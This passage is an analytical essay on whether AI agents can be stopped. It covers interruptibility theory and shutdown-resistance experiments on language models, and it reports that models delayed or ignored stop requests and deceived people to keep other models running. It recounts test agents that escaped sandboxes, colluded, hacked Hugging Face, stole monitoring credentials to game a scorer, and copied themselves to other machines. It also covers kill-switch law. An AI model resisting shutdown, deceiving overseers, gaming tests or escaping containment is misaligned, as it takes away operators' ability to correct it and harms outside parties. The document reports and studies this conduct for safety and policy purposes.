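They also disagree about what is worth giving up for safety. Thornley and his colleagues have trained simple agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths, but to prefer doing well in a run of any given length. This violates the assumption that an agent can compare every pair of outcomes. The training worked almost perfectly in small grid worlds, where an agent moves from square to square collecting coins.

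Thorstad objects that these agents do less. In one of his examples, a run lasts two steps, but the agent can add three more by pressing a button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects more coins, while the new kind leaves the length of the run to chance. He shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large if the longer run offers enough coins. This is a real drawback, though a person could reduce it by lengthening the run herself, and many people would want a person to make that decision anyway.

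### Learning from being interrupted

An agent can also learn from experience to avoid being switched off. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 10 points for cleaning a hall and 6 for cleaning an office. Half the times it enters the hall, somebody makes it leave before it can start, and it earns nothing. If it learns from the points it receives, it will value entering the hall at an average of 5 points and choose the office. Its owner only wanted it out of the way occasionally, but she has taught it to avoid the hall.

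Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, looked for learners that neither avoid nor seek interruptions in this way. They proved that Q-learning, a common method, already has this property. A Q-learner judges a step by the best action it could take next, even if it then does something else, so it still values entering the hall at 10. Sarsa, another method, judges a step by the action that actually follows, so it would learn to choose the office. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a small change to Sarsa corrects this. They also extended the result to an ideal learner with unlimited computing power in any computable world without randomness.

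Safe interruptibility is harder to keep when several agents learn together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) notes that an agent might learn from the interruptions of others. A second cleaning robot could learn to avoid the hall by watching the first one being interrupted there.

These proofs are about what a system learns from interruptions during training. They don't cover an agent that has never been interrupted but reads a message saying it soon will be and works out how that would affect its task, which agents built on language models can do.

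### An AI whose goal is to be switched off

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, discusses a stranger approach. Almost any goal may give an AI a reason to avoid being switched off, so developers could make being switched off its main goal. The AI would do useful work as its second choice, when it can't reach the switch.

Conitzer proposes putting the AI inside two sandboxes (restricted computing environments), one within the other. The outer one would be as strong as possible. The inner one would be deliberately weak, so that any ability that should worry us would also let the AI escape it and reach a simple, reliable off button just outside. For example, the designers could set up a web page that opens the inner sandbox as soon as anyone visits it. An AI that gained unrestricted access to the internet, or that could talk a person into visiting the page, could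 then reach the button at once and would switch itself off.

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson made a similar proposal in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024). They argue that shutdown is easier to define than most things we might want from an AI. They also call the arrangement a tripwire, because an AI that worked out how to escape our control would shut down instead of harming anyone.

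Conitzer sets out the conditions under which this would guarantee safety. For example, an AI might be able to escape the inner sandbox at ability level 7 and become dangerous at level 10. Developers must test an AI between those levels, say at level 8, before they build anything stronger. That AI must go straight to the button, and the developers must then stop making stronger ones. If all of this happens, they never build a level 10 AI.

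He doubts that all of this would work. Ability might jump from level 6 to level 11 between one model and the next. The designers might overlook a dangerous ability and leave no exit for it. If an AI keeps switching itself off, its developers might strengthen the inner sandbox until the AI does its work instead, which would defeat the purpose. People might also come to depend on an AI that works for years before it finds the button and switches itself off.

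An AI given the goal of shutting down might not pursue it as intended. Thornley's First Theorem also applies to an AI that wants to be off, so if it can't reach the button, it has a reason to get people to press it, perhaps by frightening them. A model with an older instruction to complete every objective might delay its shutdown until it had finished the second-choice task. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how an agent rewarded in training for steps towards shutdown could stay on indefinitely to collect more of those rewards.

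The proposal may still be useful as a precaution that developers can combine with others, which is all Conitzer claims for it. It also shows how much any goal-based solution depends on developers being able to give an AI the goal they intended.

### Thirteen models and a list of maths problems

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports the largest early experiment on whether language models let people shut them down. Palisade Research, the group behind the robot dog, ran more than 100,000 trials across thirteen models.

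Each model had to solve a series of simple maths problems, which it requested one at a time. Partway through, a message warned it that its next request would trigger a shutdown. A model that allowed the shutdown would not finish the problems. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown.

According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when nobody had told them to allow it. That isn't very surprising, because they had been told to finish the problems. When the user's message also asked them to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the instruction made clear that the shutdown mattered even if the task was unfinished, and to 2% only when the instruction said that allowing shutdown took priority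 over any other instruction.

The models also obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to the model, than when it was in the user's message. Schlatter and colleagues found this surprising, and it is awkward for companies, which would naturally put a rule about shutdown in the system prompt. Across all the conditions with an explicit instruction not to interfere with shutdown, the highest rate of interference for any model was 97%.

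Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued instead that the models had received two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and had misjudged which took priority. According to Thorstad, the two researchers tested three leading models and found that resistance disappeared once the instructions explained that a model could comply by asking for the next problem. It also disappeared when the instructions said that the model was being shut down so that it could be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. If the models had been trying to survive, this should have made them resist more.

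In a small replication published by BlueDot, a participant in a one-week AI safety project ran OpenAI's o4-mini 100 times with the original instructions. The model resisted shutdown in about 15% of runs, compared with the 23% that Schlatter and colleagues had reported for it. With instructions modelled on those of the DeepMind researchers, it resisted in none of 100 runs. This supports the DeepMind researchers' explanation for that model, although the result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

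DeepMind's explanation is probably right about most of these results. But it only explains why the models resisted, and the safety argument depends on whether they stop. People often give unclear instructions, and someone facing an emergency won't have time to rewrite them. Grok 4's 67% is also hard to attribute to confusion alone, since by then the instructions addressed the conflict directly.

Thorstad is more sceptical. He thinks the study provides little evidence about whether an AI would resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe, because it tested only one kind of task, the task was harmless, and one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance after clarification. That is fair, though his objection about the single kind of task is now weaker than when he made it.

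### 63,000 requests to stop

In October 2026, Param Biyani, Thornley and colleagues published *ShutdownMod*, a way to turn any recording of an agent's work into a shutdown test. They cut the recording off at some point, insert a request to stop, and see what a model does next. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5, using six differently worded requests at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests.

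Two sets of recordings came from standard benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks). The third, SWE-chat, came from real developers' sessions. The models could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to see whether the request came from the trusted operator. The signature check removes an ambiguity in earlier tests, where a model might have ignored a shutdown message because it suspected that an impostor had sent it.

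When the check was available, the models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on the software repairs, 3.6% on the command-line tasks and 1.4% on the developers' sessions. The researchers also ran the benchmark tests with no signature and no way to check. In other tests, they hid fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the agents read. The right response to these was to carry on. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks.

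| Model | Didn't stop when asked, check available | Didn't stop when asked, no check | Stopped for a hidden fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

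When a model can't verify who is asking it to stop, it has to guess. Gemini obeyed almost everyone, including the impostors. Fable 5 was hard to fool but also ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests. The agent that deleted its own files for a stranger on Discord made the same kind of mistake as Gemini. When Fable 5 could verify who was asking, it stopped every time on these tasks, so most of its apparent resistance was probably caution about who was asking.

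In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures to stop came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine, so doubt about the sender doesn't explain every failure. Some models tried to finish their work first. In one test, Kimi confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine, then asked to postpone the shutdown because it hadn't yet submitted a completed repair. When Kimi was told in another request that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop, it treated the order as a deadline and wrote that it needed to apply the fix quickly before the budget ran out.

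Unfinished work seems to matter as Omohundro's argument predicts, at least for some models. On the software repairs, DeepSeek's failure rate rose from 1.6% near the start of a recording to 6.1% near the end, and across the models, claims to be nearly finished became more common late in the job. But on the command-line tasks, Qwen's failure rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mainly because its responses showed less suspicion of the requests.

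Some of the failures are less worrying than they look. In 18.5% of the failures in the developers' sessions, the model agreed to stop, asked for no delay and mentioned no unfinished work, but chose the option to postpone. It may have misunderstood the menu. The wording of the request mattered too. Qwen failed to stop in 18.2% of the tests in these sessions when the message just told it to stop now. When the message said that the task had been cancelled, which removes the reason to finish it, the rate for all models together was only 0.3%.

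A company that wanted to catch such failures would have to check for more than refusals. On the benchmarks, most models that failed to stop issued the next command without explicitly refusing. Without the signature check, 77% of the failures were of this kind.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. The researchers had two other models read the transcripts and estimate how likely each was to be a test. The benchmark transcripts scored about 0.95 or higher out of 1. Transcripts from the developers' sessions scored 0.79, about the same as transcripts of real use. The rates from the developers' sessions are therefore probably the best guide to ordinary work. Four of the seven models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5, stopped every time in those sessions.

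These results are encouraging for the best models, but they only show how a model responds once a request has arrived. The researchers blocked every command the models issued, so no model could disable anything. They acknowledge that an agent that talked its operator out of ever sending the request would get a perfect score.

### Models that protected other models

In the tests described so far, each model faced its own shutdown. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, April 2026) reports a study in which researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses gave seven models a task that would lead to another AI model being shut down. All seven, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, sometimes disobeyed or deceived people to keep the other model running.

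Omohundro's argument doesn't readily explain this, because the other model's survival wouldn't help with the task. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating the human loyalty that fills their training data, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. If so, a model might resist a shutdown that doesn't interfere with any of its goals, and fixing those goals wouldn't be enough to prevent this.

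The finding matters most where companies use one AI system to supervise another. Suppose the refund agent from the earlier example had a second model as its monitor, which was meant to recommend a halt when payments went wrong. If the monitor tended to avoid getting the refund agent shut down, the alert might never come, even if the refund agent obeyed every shutdown command. This would be a failure of knowledge, line 2 of the safety argument, and a signature on the shutdown command wouldn't prevent it.

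### The model, the instructions or the set-up

The model, its instructions and the set-up it works in each affect whether an agent will stop, even when the other two stay roughly the same. With the same tasks and the same signature check, Qwen failed to stop far more often than Fable 5. Grok 4's rate of failing to stop fell from 72% to 2% when the researchers changed a few sentences in its instructions. Fable 5's rate fell from 23% to 0% when it was given a way to check who was asking, although the check came with some written instructions of its own.

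A model's willingness to stop is therefore something like solubility. Dissolving in water but not in oil is a property of sugar, but nobody can predict whether a spoonful will dissolve without knowing which liquid it is in. Similarly, a model's tendency to stop is a property of the model, and it includes how the model responds to vague orders, unsigned messages and nearly finished work. Someone who asks whether a model is corrigible needs to know which instructions it will have and how it will recognise its operator. The deployment objection is correct in that test results from one setup may not hold in another, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that the choice of model doesn't matter.

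Being willing to be switched off is also different from being in someone's power. If an agent could disable its off switch but never does, its owner can stop it only while it is willing to let her. This puts her in the position of Pettit's slave, who depends on his kindly master's goodwill. By the switch criterion, it is doubtful whether such an agent is a tool at all, even if it has obeyed every order to stop.

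If an agent cooperates with being switched off in every test, that greatly strengthens the safety argument, but it would be better not to have to rely on its cooperation. A cloud provider that can cut the power to the agent's server doesn't need it, as long as the agent hasn't started running anywhere else.

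## When a system can change where it runs

When the overnight coding agent copied its harness to a second server, it used a permission the developer had given it. A more capable agent might get hold of computers, accounts or internet access that nobody gave it. That possibility is the main reply to the deployment objection, the view that who can stop a model depends on how people deploy it. If a system can change its own deployment, who can stop it also depends on its abilities.

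The same permissions and network controls may confine one model to its server but fail to confine a stronger one, just as a one-metre fence will keep in a sheep but not a deer. Anyone who wants to know whether a model can get out therefore has to examine the model as well as the controls. In July 2026, OpenAI's controls failed to confine some of its models.

### How OpenAI's agents got out

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that each agent worked in a sandbox, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Agents running on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

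Three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the tests launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

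The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents found another way to get the answers, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they had done it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack didn't help them.

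Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. They were pursuing a test score, and these accounts don't describe them as trying to avoid shutdown. So a model could stop whenever someone asks it to and still break out of its deployment for some other reason.

Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 secrets stored there, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool. Such credentials might help an agent interfere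 with the monitoring people rely on to catch it.

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing.

### Who noticed, and which switches worked

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which was flagged by the language models it used to pick out real threats from its daily security alerts. The company shut the intruder out, fixed the weaknesses, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. It did this without knowing whose agents were responsible or which model they ran on.

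To find out what the agents had done, Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. Nobody can recall such a model, which is a drawback in other situations, but here it meant no provider could refuse to help the defenders.

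Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity in their test environment, and on July 20 they found that their agents had collected credentials stolen from Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection nine days after its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

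Several things stopped some of the activity before OpenAI shut everything down.

| Date | What stopped | What carried on or came back |
|---|---|---|
| July 5 | OpenAI took offline an internal software service that agents had taken over and were using to communicate | Tests resumed on July 7, and by July 8 agents had a new message board and internet access |
| July 12 | Many agents' runs ended at once, and the outside investigators don't know why | Other agents continued, though activity against Hugging Face fell sharply |
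| July 13 | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access | Agents went further into OpenAI's own systems |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI stopped the tests and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created | Other work with the same family of models |
| July 23 | OpenAI shut down its known work with that family and locked away the weights | One more version, which staff found and shut down on July 29 |

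As far as the published accounts show, the models themselves ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, so OpenAI could have ended the attack on Hugging Face at any time by stopping its tests, without anyone else's help. The switch criterion would therefore classify the 700 agents involved as tools, even though they were breaking into another company.

OpenAI had the means and the authority to stop the agents, but the right people did not know enough. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27, responders traced an alert to the tests, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't realise that the agents had been working together. Lines 2 and 3 of the safety argument depend on two assumptions, that people will learn of a danger and that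 they will act on it in time. Both assumptions failed here, even though OpenAI had its own security team and a working off switch.

Ending an agent's run also did not delete what it had stored. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in a shared store and used it to regain administrator access, even though nobody had restarted the earlier runs.

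Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that local interventions could be enough for the incidents seen so far. The July incident supports his view, because Hugging Face could protect itself by acting on its own machines and OpenAI could end the runs by acting on the machines it controlled. But neither step would have been enough if the agents had set up copies of their model on other people's computers.

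### What tests of self-replication measure

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent setting up a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy has to include the weights, the harness and the software that runs them.

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measured how close models were to being able to copy themselves onto new computers. Its *RepliBench* breaks the process into four abilities: obtaining the weights, getting them running on new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping access to the new computers without coming back under human control. *RepliBench* has 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups, or in 9 on the hardest versions of the tasks.

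Models were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency, but none could pass a simulated identity check of the kind banks use. They also struggled to take model weights from a well-protected system. Many of the services were simulated, and AISI tested each part separately, so passing every task would not have proved that a model could carry out the whole process. In December 2025, AISI reported that several of these abilities were improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments.

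Palisade Research tested the whole process in May 2026 in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told each model to break into another computer and set up a working copy there. The rates in the last column exclude runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Rate of working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 6% |
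| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open weights) | 124 | 77 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | 59 | 11 | 33% |

Anthropic's models went from 6% to 81% in nine months. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States, Finland and India in turn, and each copy launched the next attack. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers ended the experiment.

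The testers supplied a good deal of help:

- They told the model to replicate, so the results say little about whether it would try on its own.
- Each target had one easy weakness and no defences.
- The targets had powerful enough chips to run the copy.
- The harness approved every command automatically.
- The weights were within the model's reach.

The last of these matters most for private models. Claude and GPT could not copy themselves, because their weights are on their developers' servers, so they copied a Qwen model instead. Their results show that they could install somebody else's model on a hacked computer. To copy itself, Claude would first have to take its own weights from Anthropic, which Air and colleagues did not test. An open-weight model doesn't face this obstacle. In some runs the agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, though nobody had suggested it.

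Copies could spread even with a low success rate, as long as each one makes more than one new copy on average. If a copy succeeds 19% of the time and can attack ten suitable computers, it will make 1.9 new copies on average, and the numbers will grow. If it can find only three, it will make 0.57, and the copies will die out once people start removing them. Few computers have both a powerful chip and a weakness that is easy to exploit, which is probably the best protection at present. This protection will shrink as models learn to exploit harder weaknesses and as small models improve.

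### Stopping five hundred copies

Suppose an AI system has spread to 500 computers, and defenders have a 99% chance of stopping each copy, whatever happens to the others. On average, five copies will survive, and the chance of stopping all 500 is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

| Chance of stopping each copy | Chance of stopping all 500 | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.7% | 5 |
| 99.9% | 61% | 0.5 |
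| 99.99% | 95% | 0.05 |

In practice, the copies would not survive or fail independently. If all 500 relied on the same stolen password, changing that password might stop them all at once. If 50 of them were in a country whose government refused to help shut them down, all 50 might survive.

Survivors matter less if they can't multiply. A second sweep with the same 99% success rate would leave each original copy a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving, and give the defenders a 95% chance of stopping them all. But if each survivor had become a hundred copies by then, there would be about as many copies as before the first sweep. In Palisade's demonstration, each copy took just under an hour to produce the next. Copies that doubled every hour would need less than seven hours to recover from a sweep that stopped 99% of them.

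This is why Nicolas Papernot talks in NDTV's report about stopping every copy of a worm at once. The comparison is helpful, but AI copies would differ from ordinary worms in how they break in. An ordinary worm uses methods its author gave it, so defenders can stop it spreading by fixing the weaknesses it exploits. In Palisade's demonstration, the model exploited a different weakness on each of the three machines, so fixing one might only have delayed it.

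The other difference is size, which favours the defenders. A worm can be tiny and run on almost any computer, while even the smaller Qwen model has 27 billion weights, which take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. The model ran on a data-centre chip. Machines like that are expensive, so their owners have good reason to notice when somebody else is using them.

Vermeer has explored the idea of using "hunter/killer" AI agents to track down and disrupt a rogue system that has spread around the world. Hall's article calls this far more speculative than cutting power or network connections. Such agents could search as quickly as the copies spread, which people could not. But they would presumably have to enter strangers' computers to reach the copies, often without the owners' consent, and might damage software that people depend on. People would also need a way to turn the agents off afterwards,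 and a system built to reach every infected computer in the world would be hard to stop if it went wrong.

The alternative is to cut off power or internet access across whole regions. A shutdown wide enough to reach every copy would also disrupt hospitals, banks and the communications the defenders themselves need. Like the hospital with its scheduling agent, governments would want strong evidence before doing that much harm, and the copies could keep multiplying while they waited.

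### Flaws that people left in place

A defender of the deployment objection can answer that people decide where a system can run, sometimes carelessly, and that no AI system has escaped by ability alone. In July, OpenAI's agents shared one login to a service that could reach the internet. Hugging Face users had accidentally published their credentials, and OpenAI had left a publicly known flaw unfixed on one of its machines. In Palisade's tests, the researchers planted the weaknesses.

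OpenAI's later experiments lend this some support. OpenAI repeated the tests with the agents deployed using the harness and standing instructions from one of its products. In preliminary results, the agents' tendency to compromise outside systems fell to less than 1% of its previous level.

The answer is a good guide to who is responsible. OpenAI built the agents, chose the safeguards and restarted the tests, and it can't blame the agents for flaws that it could have fixed. But carelessness explains only part of what happened, because the agents also used several previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems and in the software OpenAI was running. People had left those flaws in place only in the sense that they had written imperfect software, and all large programs are imperfect. A flaw that no current model can find becomes a way to escape once a stronger model can find it, even if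 nobody has changed the deployment.

The number of agents also makes containment harder. If each agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one of 10,000 would succeed is more than 99.99% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). In July, an agent that found something useful could post it for hundreds of others.

Defenders can use AI too. Hugging Face used it to detect the attack, and OpenAI has since used its own models to search for weaknesses in its systems. Some barriers hold however capable a model is. An agent can't hack its way out of a computer that isn't connected to any other, though it might persuade a person to carry something out for it. But OpenAI connected its agents to the software service because many of their tasks required it. Agents are usually more useful with more connections, so people will keep adding them.

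Private companies' precautions will also matter less once anyone can run a model with similar abilities. In 2026 AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking abilities of private models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open ones, to match its July agents soon.

*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. They are probably right, because whenever a developer builds its strongest model yet, it is hard to check whether the sandbox will hold. Older models can check the sandbox but may miss flaws that the new one would find. To check with the new model, the developer has to run it before knowing whether the sandbox will hold, and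 then trust it to report every way out.

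## How law and company rules treat the off switch

Nobody can be sure that a sandbox will hold a new model, so many lawmakers want someone to be able to stop the model if it gets out. Some rules treat the off switch as part of the duty that makers and users of AI have to everyone else. But the main rules on products and legal persons don't make an AI system's status as a product depend on whether people can turn it off, as the switch criterion would.

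### What makes software a product

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Under the directive, a manufacturer has to compensate people injured by a defective product, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. Software counts as a product, and a company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, whether or not anyone can stop the software.

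Under the directive, a manufacturer normally isn't liable for a defect that arose after the product left its hands. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, that was within its control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates or authorises other people's changes. Suppose someone buys a robot vacuum in 2027, and an update in 2029 makes its battery overheat and starts a fire. The maker can't escape liability by proving that the vacuum was safe in 2027.

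The power to update a vacuum is a power to change it, not to stop it, though the company could probably send an update that disables it. If the company could no longer update the vacuum, the vacuum would still be a product, and the company would still be liable for any defect the vacuum had when sold. The change would only limit which later defects the company had to pay for.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida considered in May 2025 whether a chatbot app is a product. Megan Garcia had sued the company behind Character.AI, an app in which people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The judge treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not where they concerned ideas or expression within it, and let her product liability claims go ahead on that basis.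 The company could have switched the whole app off, but the judge's distinction didn't depend on that. This was an early ruling by a trial judge, and other courts need not follow it.

In the United States, Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, with no exception for an AI that nobody can switch off. Something can be a legal person even if it is easy to shut down. A company is one because it can own property and sue, even though a court can dissolve it.

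### Seven binding stops in forty sets of rules

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies for governing AI, and found that only seven contain a binding stop requirement. He counted any rule that lets a public authority order a halt, obliges a private party to carry one out, or requires the ability to halt to be built in. Only three of the seven apply to a system in operation, while the other four apply to a service or to somebody's use of it.

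Some of those four have little to do with dangerous agents. In California, a company that licenses out its AI system must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has removed the system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. The system keeps running for everyone else. China's 2023 rules require providers to stop generating illegal content they discover. Its 2026 rules on humanlike chatbots are more relevant because they require a provider that finds a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the records.

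The three laws that reach a running system differ mainly in who decides.

| Law | Who can have the system stopped | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The person whom the system's user assigns to oversee it | No public authority can use the stop |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | The head of any central government agency, to prevent imminent harm to people | Nobody has a duty to build the stop |
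| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 | The developer or provider, and a state agency when necessary | It normally applies only after a serious incident |

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose whom to hire, so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The Act's preamble adds that a system should have built-in constraints that it cannot override itself. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

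National authorities have separate powers under the Act to make a company fix, withdraw or recall a dangerous system, but they can give the company up to 15 working days, or three weeks, to do so. In that time, an agent working around the clock at the refund agent's speed would take about 1.5 million actions. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must suspend it sooner if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, but, as Perez points out, the organisation itself judges whether it has such a reason.

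The Act can also give the duty to the wrong company. A firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on it generally becomes the legal provider. Suppose a small firm substantially modifies a recruitment system that still runs on the original developer's servers. The small firm now has to supply the stop button, although the developer is better able to stop the system. The developer must still cooperate and give reasonable technical access, but these duties are for checking that the system meets the rules, not for stopping it.

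An older Korean law requires developers, providers and users to obey a request for an emergency shutdown unless they have good cause not to, but the government can only recommend that they build the means to do it. An agency could therefore request a shutdown that a company has no way to carry out. A newer Korean law, in force since January 2026, mentions emergency shutdowns only in order to fund research into how they might work.

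Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, is the most complete in assigning responsibilities. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also require a suspension. For systems already running when the law took effect, the authorities can act during a transitional period if they find a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred.

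None of the forty covers the servers an agent runs on, the chips in them or the power supply. This gap matters most for agents like the hypothetical one that pays for its own servers in four countries, because the companies that own those servers would have to act.

### Three American proposals

No American law specifically gives anyone the power to halt a running AI system. In June, the federal government used export controls, which exist for a different purpose, to have two Anthropic models withdrawn. Legislators have proposed three laws that would directly address stopping AI systems.

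| | SB 1047 (California) | AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | AI Emergency Button Act (US Senate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it would switch off | A model, its training, and every derivative the developer controls | A model's processing, users' access, particular accounts or patterns of use, or the whole system | An advanced model sold in the United States |
| Who would decide | The developer, under conditions stated in advance | The developer, or the Secretary of Homeland Security after an incident | The developer |
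| Where it stands | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | It went to a House subcommittee after its introduction on July 23, 2026 | A senator blocked its fast passage on September 16, 2026 |

SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a "full shutdown", as the bill called it, might disrupt critical infrastructure. It would also have extended the shutdown duty to operators of large computing clusters, which could have included some of the host companies that current laws leave out.

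The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most detailed of the three. It would cover systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act if one of four things had happened:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
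- It did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or cost at least $100 million.
- It concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes this power as covering AI systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill's text is narrower in one way, because the Secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred". But three of the four types of incident could happen before anyone was hurt, so the Secretary might still be able to act early enough.

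The bill defines the fourth incident very broadly. If a coding agent deletes a failing test so that its work appears to pass, it is pursuing a goal that nobody intended, and that could count as a loss of control. Any order from the Secretary would have to be proportionate, so such a minor fault might lead to no order at all. Still, the bill leaves a great deal to one official's judgement. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours or go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking the Secretary would not suspend the order.

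A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. If it earned $500 million a year from its system, or about $1.4 million a day, the maximum fine would far exceed the revenue it lost by complying. A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year might find it cheaper to pay the fine, but the Secretary could then have the Attorney General take it to court.

The AI Emergency Button Act, a bill by Republican Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and make the model's developer, rather than the government, responsible for using it (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). This avoids giving the government a new power that it might misuse. But companies often lack the incentive to use a kill switch, and Lieu's bill deals with that problem better.

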